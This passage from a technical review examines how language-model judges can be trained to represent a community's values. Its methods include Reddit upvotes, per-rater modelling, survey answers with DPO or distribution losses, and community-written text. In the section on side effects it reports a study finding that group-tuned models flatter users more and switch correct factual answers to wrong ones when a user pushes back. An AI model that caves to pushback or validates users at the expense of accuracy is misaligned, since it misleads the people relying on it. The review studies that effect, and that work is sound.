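In an earlier version of *VASTU*, GPT-4o with no examples had an AUROC of 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.41. F1 combines the share of high comments that a judge finds with the share of its HIGH verdicts that are correct. If the test data were balanced, these scores imply that GPT-4o answered HIGH for about 29 percent of the high comments and 13 percent of the low ones. AUROC is then the average of the shares of high and low comments it labeled correctly, (0.29 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.58. GPT-4o would also have given both comments the same label in about 65 percent of the pairs, and AUROC counts each of those ties as half correct. Using GPT-4o's probabilities instead of its labels could have separated many of these pairs.

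Muschelli suggests a fairer comparison, which is to turn the continuous scores into hard labels at their best cutoff. *VASTU* doesn't report this, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the encoder's scores for high and low comments follow two bell curves of equal width. The best hard-label AUROC is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. ModernBERT's 0.74 becomes about 0.68, and its lead over the best prompted model shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.06. The difference in answer format therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap.

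Goyal and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter models to output only a label, but their reported results can't come from hard labels on balanced data. Hard labels with an AUROC of 0.65 must have an F1 score of at least 0.46, and the earlier version gives Gemma an F1 of only 0.42. The researchers probably calculated AUROC from the probabilities behind the labels. If so, the tuned models' scores of 0.64 to 0.71 correspond to hard-label scores of about 0.60 to 0.65. That range includes the best prompted score of 0.62, so the evidence that small tuned models beat large prompted ones is weak.

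The prompted models probably also did worse because they were asked whether a comment would be in the top 5 percent by upvotes, when half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer LOW most of the time, while tuned models could learn the real proportion from their training data. Goyal and colleagues criticize the prompted models for rejecting over 80 percent of valued comments in some conditions, but those rejections may be partly a reasonable response to the question.

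A developer can avoid both problems by asking the judge for a numerical score and using a sample of the community's votes to choose the cutoff. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did something similar with Claude Opus 4.8, whose token probabilities aren't available. It asked the model for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers.

After these corrections, the best encoder probably still outperforms the prompted models in *VASTU*. But those models are no longer current, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the strongest models of late 2026.

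### What the prompted judges got wrong

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts along with its explanations. Two of the most common mistakes came from a general idea of quality that many communities don't share. GPT-4o treated short or obvious comments as low-effort, although members often upvote a quick joke. It also penalized profanity not aimed at anyone, even in communities where members swear freely.

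Other mistakes came from a lack of context about the community. GPT-4o dismissed inside jokes in gaming forums as irrelevant and took sarcasm literally. It sometimes applied the wrong standard of evidence, for example approving comments that sounded authoritative but would not satisfy the experts on r/AskHistorians.

The penalties for swearing and brevity are orientation errors in Chun's sense, so moving the cutoff can't correct them. Tuning on votes might correct them, since it shows the judge which comments with swearing did well. Telling the judge in the prompt that members enjoy short jokes and don't mind swearing might also help, and would be much easier to try.

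GPT-4o wrongly rejected some replies as unclear because it couldn't see the comments they answered. A developer can fix this by including those comments.

These categories rest partly on GPT-4o's own explanations, which may not show what produced its verdicts. Goyal and colleagues did not classify the tuned models' errors in the same way, so it isn't clear which of these mistakes tuning removes.

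### One judge for all communities or one for each

Communities value different qualities in comments. In the advice forums, features such as politeness and supportiveness most strongly predicted that members would value a comment. In gaming, science and politics, the same features counted slightly against a comment. Comments that used "I" did well in the advice forums, where people share their experience, and badly in the science forums.

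Training a separate model for each forum helped logistic regression most, raising its AUROC by 0.04, because a pooled logistic regression has to give each feature the same weight in every forum. ModernBERT gained only 0.01. A text encoder can probably infer the kind of forum from a comment's subject and style and adjust its standards to match. Pooling also gave ModernBERT up to 60,000 training comments, compared with about 4,000 for each separate model.

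*The Language of Approval* (2025) found a larger benefit on Reddit, using models based on linguistic features. A single pooled model scored 0.654, while separate models averaged 0.726, and the best scored 0.91.

Part of that difference may come from how the researchers calculated it. They scored the pooled model on comments from all the communities together, so it had to rank comments from different forums against each other, while the separate models only ranked comments within their own forums. A pooled model that rates every gaming comment a little too highly scores lower on this test, even if it ranks the gaming comments perfectly among themselves. *VASTU* appears to make the same comparison, so the real benefit of separate models may be even smaller than 0.01 for its best encoder. A developer can check this by scoring the pooled model on one community at a time.

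The effect of separate training is less clear for language models tuned with LoRA. *VASTU* describes training them on data from specific communities, but also leaves community-specific LoRA models to future work, so the LoRA models' scores could come from separate adapters or from a shared one.

*PrefPalette* (2025) trains a model to recognize attributes such as verbosity and sarcasm, then learns how much weight each Reddit community gives them. It found that r/AskHistorians values verbosity and r/MaliciousCompliance values sarcasm. This approach may suit small communities, because they can share the model that recognizes sarcasm and need their own votes only to learn whether members like it. Members can also inspect the attribute weights and object to them.

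### Votes as evidence of values

Fine-tuning a judge on a community's votes assumes that votes reflect values, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) analyzed highly upvoted Reddit comments and found most of the values that earlier qualitative studies had identified, as well as some that those studies had missed.

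But votes also depend on other things, such as how early a comment appeared. The earlier version of *VASTU* lists voting noise among its error types, because some results probably depended on timing, visibility or mood. No judge could predict those results from the text alone, so a perfect judge of the community's values would still score below 1.

A vote total also hides disagreement. A comment with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, although only the first divides the community. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss controversial comments that many members value. A judge trained on totals can learn what tends to be popular but not how opinion is split, so a developer who wants a judge to match the distribution of opinion needs individual ratings.

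The voters also don't necessarily represent the community's members. Many people read a forum without voting, and visitors can vote in public forums they don't belong to. The comments in *VASTU* date from May 2016 to February 2017, so a judge trained on their votes might misrepresent the same communities today, especially the political ones.

Developers can instead ask members what they value. The Behavioral Data Science Lab's *Reddit Community Values Surveys* used open-ended answers from 39 Reddit users to draw up a list of 29 values, then surveyed 2,769 users across 2,151 communities. Surveying members avoids the effects of timing and visibility, but this survey has too few answers per community to train a judge for most of them. What people say they value may also differ from what they upvote, in which case the developer has to decide which one the judge should follow.

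### Learning the raters instead of the group

If each rating is linked to the person who gave it, a developer can train a judge to predict how each rater tends to answer. The developer can then combine the predictions for many raters to estimate how the group would divide.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what a judge learns from such data. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks: the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness tasks that Occhipinti and colleagues used, plus the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. They tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B with LoRA to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text.

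Four versions of the judge were trained with different information about the rater. The first received only the text. The second also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. The third received the text and an arbitrary number that identified the rater, and the fourth received the text, the number and the demographics.

When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, giving the judge a rater's demographics improved its predictions a little, and giving it the rater's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain, because the judge had already learned how each person rates.

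When the test contained only raters the judge had never seen, neither the rater's number nor their demographics helped noticeably. The number couldn't have helped, because the judge hadn't seen it in training. But demographics should have helped if the judge had learned how women or college graduates tend to rate.

Orlikowski and colleagues found an explanation by comparing raters with rare and common profiles: the judge had mostly used demographics to recognize individuals. Among the familiar raters, demographics helped most when nobody else in the test shared the person's profile, and brought no consistent benefit for common profiles. If only one rater is an Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her just as an ID number would.

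If the same community members appear in the training and test data, a fine-tuned judge that has memorized their habits can appear to understand the whole community. Testing whether it represents other members requires keeping all of some members' votes and ratings out of training, as well as some texts.

Groups may still have shared patterns despite this result. Some tasks had few raters to learn from. For chatbot safety, the training data had only 86 raters when the test used new people. But the sentiment task had 1,036, and demographics didn't help there either.

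Predicting an individual's rating is also harder than predicting a group's average. For example, Occhipinti and colleagues found that Black raters' offensiveness ratings differed from the average by only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. A difference that small will rarely change the best guess about one person's rating, but it could matter for the average of a thousand people. A judge could therefore fail Orlikowski and colleagues' test and still learn something useful about a group's average.

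All the raters lived in the United States, and their profiles didn't include religion or politics, which may predict ratings better than age or education, at least for texts on those subjects. Results also differ between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in which demographics improved predictions and raters' ID numbers made them worse.

Even without information about the rater, the tuned judges predicted new people's ratings better than a prompted Llama 3 did. So some of what a judge learns from one set of members carries over to others, although part of what carries over may be how people in general use the rating scale.

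Identifying the raters helped most on texts that divided them, where the judge given the raters' identifying numbers came closest to the real spread of ratings. A developer can therefore have the judge predict every training member's rating of a new text and use the spread of those predictions as the group's verdict. This works only to the extent that the training members resemble the rest of the group.

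## Fine-tuning on a group's survey answers

Polling organizations choose respondents to represent a population, whereas a forum's votes come from whoever was reading. Pollsters also record details such as each respondent's party, education and income. A developer who wants a judge to represent Republicans can therefore look up how Republicans answered hundreds of questions about politics, family and work. The drawback is that surveys ask people for their own opinions, but a judge has to rate what somebody else wrote.

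Nearly all of the evidence comes from tests in which models predict survey answers or choose between ready-made opinions. None of these studies used a survey-trained judge's verdicts to train another model.

### From a survey question to a training pair

A survey answer is a tick in a box, so the developer has to turn it into something like a chatbot conversation. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this with 1,506 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. (They are a different team from Zhao, Dang and Grover, who built the module that learns from a group's answers.)

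One Pew question asks whether girls get too much or too little of a certain kind of encouragement. A language model rewrites the question as a user's message that gives no opinion and doesn't list the survey's options, such as "Do you think we do enough to encourage girls?" (an invented example). It then writes replies of two to five sentences, each arguing for one of the options. A check discards replies that refuse to answer or stay neutral.

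The chosen reply argues for the group's most common survey answer, and the rejected reply argues for any other option. Democrats most often answered "too little emphasis" and Republicans most often answered "about right", so a reply arguing for "too little emphasis" is the chosen one in the Democrats' data but can be the rejected one in the Republicans' data.

Zhao and colleagues used a question for a group only if more than 30 members had answered it. They also dropped questions on which all the groups being compared had the same favorite answer, since a model can't learn from those what sets one group apart. This left 450 training questions for men and women and 939 for the two parties, or 28,170 pairs per party at 30 pairs per question.

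The conversion treats every answer as a value, even when it isn't one. One question asks whether people have reduced their work hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. These answers describe behavior, which may depend on what people could afford, but the conversion turns them into opposing positions for a model to defend.

### Imitation and direct preference optimization

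The simplest way to train on these pairs is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen reply and ignores the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both replies. For a chosen reply C and a rejected reply R, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(p(C) / p₀(C)) − log(p(R) / p₀(R)) ] )

where p is the model's current probability for the whole reply, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.1.

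Each reply's score is β × log(p / p₀), and the loss is the negative log of the probability, computed from these scores, that the chosen reply is preferred to the rejected one.

Before training, p equals p₀, so both scores are 0, the chosen reply has a 50 percent chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen reply eight times as probable as before and the rejected reply a quarter as probable, their scores become 0.21 and −0.14. The gap of 0.35 gives the chosen reply a 59 percent chance of winning, and the loss falls to 0.53. An 80-token reply becomes eight times as probable if each token becomes only 2.6 percent more probable.

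If training makes both replies eight times as probable, perhaps because both are blunter than the model's usual style, the imitation loss falls, but the DPO loss stays at 0.69 because the gap is still 0. DPO therefore mostly teaches the model whatever distinguishes the two replies, which in these pairs should be the opinion.

### One group's answers or everyone's

Zhao and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each group with each training method. On 265 new questions, they counted a model's answer as the option whose prewritten replies it assigned the highest probability. The table covers only questions on which two groups had different favorite answers.

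| Method | Own group's favorite | Other group's favorite |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Imitation | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The right-hand column is needed because a model can match a group better without learning anything specific to it. An untrained model sometimes picks an answer that hardly any American would give. Training on any Americans' answers should correct that, so a model trained on Republicans' answers could match Democrats better too. If this were the only effect, both columns would rise. With DPO, the own-group rate rose by 11.5 points and the other-group rate fell by 1.1, so the models learned something specific to their groups. With imitation, both rates rose, though the own-group rate rose far more.

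DPO's advantage is still modest. When a DPO model picked one of the two groups' favorite answers, it picked the right group's about 59 percent of the time, up from 50 percent before training. The gap between the two columns was widest for political parties, at 27 points, and narrowest for marital status, at 7. Across all questions, including those on which groups agree, average mode match rose from 40 percent to 45 percent with imitation and 47 percent with DPO.

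The result for labels is weaker evidence against label prompting than it looks, because the prompt described the *user* as a member of the group. A developer assigning values to a judge would normally instruct the model to answer as a member would, which this prompt didn't do.

### Unequal gains from equal data

Every group's average match improved under DPO, but some improved much more than others. Mode match rose from 40 to 53 percent for Democrats and from 35 to 42 percent for Republicans. It rose 9 points for women and 3 for men, although the untrained models had matched men slightly better. It also rose more for people who had never married than for married people, but the difference was only just larger than chance could explain. The differences by education and income could be due to chance.

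Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that already lean left are harder to train toward Republican answers, but didn't test this. Republicans might also disagree more among themselves on these questions, which would make their most common answer harder to predict. As a useful control for such explanations, Zhao and colleagues propose training on random groups of respondents to see how much the gains vary even then. They also trained each adapter only once, so part of the variation could come from differences between training runs.

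One possible remedy is to train a single model for all the groups and concentrate on whichever it currently fits worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts DPO to do this by putting the group's identity in the prompt and minimizing the largest loss among the groups instead of the average. It reports better results for the worst-served groups and smaller differences between groups. A developer who needs a judge for only one group might still do better with a separate adapter, since it can be fitted to that group alone.

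### What else the training changes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured it on inputs that were unrelated to the survey questions and named no group. One set consisted of posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly each reply from the model being tested validated the poster.

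Models trained with DPO on Democrats' answers averaged 2.9 for validation, and those trained on Republicans' answers averaged 2.7. Compared with the untrained models, the Republican versions validated authors less in all four cases, while the Democratic versions validated them more in three.

When a user responded to answers on factual questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the Democratic versions changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10 percent of questions, compared with 13 percent for the Republican versions. Pushback still improved the accuracy of three of the four models, because they corrected more answers than they changed from right to wrong.

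Imitation had a larger effect on style. It made every model hedge less, by more than a full point on a five-point scale, while DPO left hedging almost unchanged on average. This is expected, because none of the training replies hedged. Imitation copied their bluntness, but in DPO the chosen and rejected replies were equally blunt, so the style canceled out. This is a reason to prefer DPO for training a judge, since a developer who assigns it Republican values doesn't also want it to dislike careful wording.

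Zhao and colleagues caution that some of these shifts may be moral views carried over from the survey rather than deference to the user. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in the hospital, then argued with his supervisor about his lunch break. A Democratic version blamed the employer, while a Republican version defended workplace rules. The most similar training question was about reducing work hours for family, on which the parties' answers differ. In another post, a father had refused to let his daughter join an astronomy club. The Democratic version doubted his decision but was warm toward him, while the Republican version backed it in cooler terms. Greater agreement with users wouldn't explain both responses.

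Some of this carryover would be welcome in a judge, since a developer who assigns it Democratic values presumably wants them to affect cases that no survey covers. But giving in to pushback makes the judge less reliable without representing anybody's values.

It is hard to predict how far such changes spread. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can infer an ideology from their training data and apply it to subjects that the data never linked to that ideology. Mixing in ordinary training data did not prevent this. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to like coastal teams and another to like southern teams. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, although the original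 model almost always answered 9. The paper offers no clear explanation.

By contrast, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings of chatbot responses and found no significant spillover. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't change how emotionally aware a model's responses were. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only those two qualities. The result also suggests that ratings of responses may be safer training data than opinions, though no study has compared the two directly.

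### Training on the whole spread of answers

Keeping only a group's most common answer makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 95–5 split. A developer can instead train the model to predict the share of the group that chose each option. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, did this with a dataset called SubPOP. The prompt describes a group and asks a survey question, and the model's probabilities for the option letters are its prediction. The loss for one question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

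Σ h(a) × log( h(a) / p(a) )

where h(a) is the share of the group that chose option a and p(a) is the model's probability for it. Like a base model's original training, this penalizes a model more for neglecting a minority than for overstating it. If a group splits 70–30, the loss is 0.15 for a prediction of 90–10 and 0.08 for one of 50–50.

Suh and colleagues trained four base models on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They tested the models on new questions from Pew and from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs, and measured error as the earth mover's distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers. On the new Pew questions, the error of Llama 3 70B was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. Giving every answer option equal probability would have produced an error of 0.178, and two samples from the same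 group would differ by about 0.031. Across the four models, training reduced the error by 32 to 46 percent on the new Pew questions and by 39 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey.

The gains were also fairly equal across groups. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 38 to 54 percent of the gap between label prompting and the sampling limit in each of the 22 groups. It closed about 45 percent for age groups that weren't in the training data. More data would reduce the error slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions gave at least 72 percent of the total improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would reduce Mistral 7B's error only from 0.096 to 0.07.

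A model can do well on an unseen group without having learned how that group differs from others. Young Americans, for example, answer many questions much as other Americans do, so a model that learned only the national pattern would also improve on them. Suh and colleagues tested whether the model had learned group differences by prompting it with one education level and comparing its predictions with the real answers of another. After training, the error grew with the gap between the two levels, much as the differences between people's real answers do. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

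*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that can be used to estimate how much of the gain is specific to a group. The team trained seven models with the same kind of loss on 46 countries' answers to the World Values Survey, then tested them again with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

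The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.613 before training and 0.823 after. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model still scored 0.786. Across the seven models, an average of about three quarters of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what the models learned was how people in general answer such questions, rather than how people in a particular country do.

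The same Llama model scored about 0.89 on familiar questions for new countries and 0.78 on new questions. The other Llama model and both Vicuna models also scored lower on new questions, but the three Qwen models did not. Training also helped on an entirely new survey, raising Llama's mode match from 47 to 56 percent for one set of countries. Every model still predicted smaller differences between countries than exist. A judge with this fault would make the assigned value systems look too much alike, even if its average error was low.

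### When members of a group disagree

Survey shares can train a model to predict answers, but a chatbot or a judge also has to handle whole replies. A developer might try to represent disagreement by running DPO on everyone's preferences, even conflicting ones. Suppose 70 percent of the pairs favor reply A over reply B and 30 percent favor B. The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which correctly represents a 70 percent preference. But the score is β × log(p / p₀), where p is the reply's probability under the trained model and p₀ is its probability before training. With β at 0.1, the two replies' values of log(p / p₀) therefore have to differ by 8.5. If the model started out equally likely to give either reply, it would end up about 4,800 times as likely to give A as B.

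The scores would then represent the group correctly even though the model's own replies almost never expressed the minority's view. A developer who uses such a model as a judge should therefore calculate the scores instead of asking the model which reply it prefers. This method works only if the training data contains the conflicting preferences. In data built from the most common answers, like that of Zhao and colleagues, the same opinion is preferred in every pair, so nothing in training stops the model at 0.85.

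*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai et al., 2024) proposes Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which trains a model to produce a token for a belief, such as "very bad job", and then write a reply that expresses it. One part of the loss trains the belief probabilities to match the distribution of the group's survey answers. The other part is DPO with the belief included in the prompt. Preferences from members who disagree about a policy no longer conflict in training, because they apply under different beliefs.

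The researchers turned survey questions about global issues into conversations and trained separate models for three countries. For Pythia 2.8B, the larger of the two models they fine-tuned, the table gives the average distance between the predicted and real distributions of beliefs, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | Imitation | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
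| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO did much worse than imitation, as the calculation above suggests, and GDPO did best everywhere. GDPO also had the lowest distance in a test on real movie reviews, where the belief was a star rating. The other model was GPT-2 Large, and both models are tiny by current standards. Yao and colleagues also appear to have split their data by conversation rather than by survey question, so many test conversations may have been rewordings of questions the model had already seen. They did not test GDPO on groups outside the training data.

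GDPO requires data on the belief behind each preference. Survey answers provide this, but most datasets of preferences between chatbot replies don't. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the beliefs with software that detects a text's stance, but this would introduce errors.

### Whether the spread survives training

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found that training on survey answers can make a model's answers less varied even while it makes them more accurate. The models had to predict individual answers to the World Values Survey from a short description of each respondent, including their country, religion and general outlook. DPO raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for always giving each question's most common answer. But the standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 64 to 50 percent of that of the real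 answers, and for Nigeria it was only 11 percent. Sampling from the model's probabilities, instead of taking the most probable answer, changed fewer than 4 percent of the answers, so the probabilities had become heavily concentrated on one answer.

The model still came closer to the real distributions overall, because its answers were better centered. Imitation also preserved more of the real spread than DPO did. On Qwen 3.5 9B, both methods reached about 53 percent accuracy, but imitation kept 68 percent of the spread and DPO kept 62 percent.

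Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) are more optimistic about imitation in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match. For example, if people split 70–30, two random people agree 58 percent of the time, while a model that splits 90–10 agrees with itself 82 percent of the time, 1.4 times as often. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Training the models to imitate enough individual answers brought all four close to 1 on three large surveys. With too little data, a model could end up too uniform or too varied.

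These findings are compatible. Ziaei's models learned from only 15 questions and were tested on six new ones, and the largest model was trained with DPO, which tends to exaggerate majorities. Skobelev and colleagues' measure also does not depend on which answer is popular, so a model that predicts 30–70 when the truth is 70–30 gets a perfect ratio of 1.

Fine-tuning may add less when a prompted model already predicts well. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its predictions in advance and compared two fine-tuned models with a prompted one. The fine-tuned models were better at predicting which questions would divide people most, but no better at ranking the questions by average answer (correlations of 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.71 for the prompted model). The prompted model could barely predict how answers would differ by political ideology, getting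 the direction right on 52 percent of 21 questions, about as often as a coin toss. The fine-tuned models' correlations for ideological differences were 0.11 and 0.54, so it isn't clear that training fixes the problem.

### From opinions to verdicts on responses

None of these studies shows that a judge trained on a group's opinions will rate responses as the group would. Cao and colleagues say their models are suitable only for predicting survey answers. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this by having models compare ready-made replies, but each reply openly argued for one survey option. A judge more often compares two replies that both help with a budget or a family quarrel and differ only slightly in their values.

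People also don't always prefer the reply they agree with. Someone who supports the death penalty may rate a fair summary of both sides above a one-sided defense of it. A judge can't learn this from the data from Zhao and colleagues, because the conversion discards every neutral reply before training. The judge might learn that Republicans prefer conservative replies to liberal ones, but it would have no evidence about whether they want a chatbot to take sides at all.

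A developer can test whether a group's survey answers are a good substitute for its members' judgments of responses. The developer shows members a few hundred of the reply pairs made from the survey answers, adds a balanced reply to each pair, and asks which reply they prefer. If members often choose the balanced one, the survey answers are a poor substitute.

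## Training on what a community has written

Pollsters have never surveyed most communities, but many have published years of posts, articles or sermons. A developer can fine-tune a model on this writing, which is plentiful and includes subjects that no questionnaire covers. However, it contains few explicit judgments. A post shows only what one member chose to say, unlike the upvotes that Goyal and colleagues trained on, which show which comments members valued. The model therefore learns to write like a member, and the developer has to infer from the model's writing what members would approve of.

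The evidence comes mostly from predicting survey answers and imitating members' posts. None of these studies used a model's verdicts to train another model.

### From tweets to a verdict

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans, using about 4.8 million tweets for each. All the tweets predated the April 2020 national survey used to test the models. GPT-2 is a small base model, so the researchers couldn't simply ask it for a rating.

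Suppose the question is which party thinks better of Anthony Fauci, who was then a leading government adviser on the pandemic. Each model receives the words "Dr. Anthony Fauci is the" and completes them 1,000 times. Software classifies the sentiment of each completed tweet as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the average score is the community's stance. For example, 400 positive, 350 neutral and 250 negative tweets would give a stance of 0.15. The method predicts that the party with the higher stance likes him more.

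After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero", at 10.4 percent. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0 percent, although "hero" came third at 2.1 percent. In the survey, Democrats rated Fauci more highly than Republicans did, but only by about 8 points out of 100. The models' words suggest a much wider divide, perhaps because people with strong feelings about him tweeted more.

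A developer could judge a chatbot's reply similarly, by having the model write comments on it and measuring their sentiment, but sentiment is an unreliable sign of approval. For example, a tweet calling Fauci the victim of a disgraceful smear campaign sounds negative but supports him. The probability the model assigns to the reply is also an unreliable sign, because community members may often write insults that they wouldn't want from a chatbot.

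The test was to predict which party rated each of the survey's 30 people and groups more favorably. With its best prompt, CommunityLM averaged 29.2 correct answers over five runs. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 21. Two simpler methods each scored 28: averaging the sentiment of real tweets that contained the person's surname or the group's name, and prompting an early GPT-3 model with "As a Republican, I think" or its Democratic equivalent. CommunityLM's lead was about one item, and Jiang and colleagues chose the best of four prompts by comparing their scores on the same 30 items. Between 65 and 70 percent of the tweets the models generated from that prompt were already in their training data, which may be why searching the real tweets worked nearly as well.

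### Having a stronger model write the training data

Training on raw posts also makes a model ramble and go off topic. In *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *PERSONAJUDGE*, had GPT-4o turn forum discussions into short questions and answers before training. They used five political Reddit forums, including r/Liberal and r/Conservative, and three about diet: r/keto, r/WeightLossAdvice and r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders.

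GPT-4o received 50 comments on one topic from each forum and wrote questions and the answer each forum's members would give. For a question about taxing legal marijuana, the r/Liberal answer was that the taxes should fund public services and health initiatives, while the r/Conservative answer was to avoid high taxes because they strengthen black markets. He et al. fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 for each forum on these open-ended answers, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written from the forums' comments.

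The table gives the percentage of correct answers on topics that were not in the training data. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Llama, politics | Llama, diet | GPT-3.5, politics | GPT-3.5, diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comments in the prompt | 20.2 | 27.3 | 50.1 | 58.6 |
| Forum's name in the prompt | 54.9 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
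| Fine-tuning and forum's name | 60.9 | 60.3 | 66.5 | 62.6 |

Fine-tuning easily beat putting 300 relevant comments in the prompt, but that was a weak baseline for Llama, which often responded to the long prompt with irrelevant text. Adding fine-tuning to a prompt that named the forum gained 6 points for Llama on politics and between 1 and 2.5 points elsewhere. Each political forum had only a few dozen test questions, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

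The larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote both the training examples and the test answers. He and colleagues told it to rely only on the comments, but that instruction can't guarantee that it ignored its own assumptions about conservatives or dieters. To check the test answers, they asked people who knew the subjects to search the forums and answer a sample of the questions. These annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 75 percent of the questions for r/Liberal, but only 55 percent for r/Conservative and r/AskThe_Donald, and 50 percent for r/EDAnonymous. He and colleagues call the agreement strong for most forums, which seems to overstate it.

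Across the seven forums checked, annotators who had searched the forums matched GPT-4o's answer key about 61 percent of the time. The best method in each column of the table scored between 61 and 67 percent, so the models agreed with GPT-4o at least as well as the annotators did. A higher score might therefore only mean that a model had learned more of GPT-4o's interpretation.

The prompt also asked for questions that would draw different answers from different forums. The resulting data is efficient, but it leaves out much of what the forums have in common and gives each forum a single answer, even when its members disagree. A judge trained on such data might learn to exaggerate group differences, as some judges do when given only a group label.

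### Community models as advisers to a larger model

A small model trained on a community's writing may capture the community's views but reason poorly. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) pairs such models with a larger one. It fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and social media. Each copy generates a comment on a question, and the larger model uses the comments to answer. To represent one group, the larger model selects the comment that best reflects that group and bases its answer on it.

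A developer can also use the comments to estimate how opinion in a population divides. The larger model answers once after reading each comment, and the developer averages the answer probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. If the model gives reply A a probability of 80 percent after the left-leaning comment and 30 percent after the right-leaning one, and the two communities have equal weight, the estimated support for A is 55 percent. The larger model needs no training, so a developer can use a commercial model if its provider makes token probabilities available.

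On a set of American survey questions, the comments raised ChatGPT's mode match with demographic groups from 53.1 to 56.4 percent. The gain was larger for political parties, from 45.7 to 54.0 percent, which makes sense because the advisers had learned from partisan text. For religious groups, the gain was only 1.3 points. Mode match also rose for men and women, from 53.1 to 58.6 percent, even though none of the advisers represented either sex, so part of the benefit may come from having any relevant comment to consider.

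In a test closer to judging, models had to decide whether a stated value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. ChatGPT's accuracy was 73.0 percent with the comments, compared with 65.9 percent with the best competing method.

The larger model leaves out some of what its advisers wrote and adds material of its own. When several models had to summarize all six comments, the average summary reflected only 51 percent of them, and 34 percent of its sentences contained something that no adviser had written. A judge built this way could still bring in the larger model's values, so a developer should compare its verdicts with those of the advisers.

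Adding a community requires only one more small model. The original six models improved the match with American survey answers by 26 percent but with Nigerian answers by only 9 percent, because their training text came mostly from Western sources. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultural norms reduced the remaining error for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent.

### Training on simulated conversations

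*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) uses model-generated conversations in place of a community's writing. In its method, CLCA, Llama 3.1 70B plays two people in an everyday scene, such as a teahouse in Suzhou. The prompt describes the culture in general terms, such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective" for China. GPT-4 discards poor conversations, and a model labels the intention behind each line. Smaller models then train on the conversations and the intentions.

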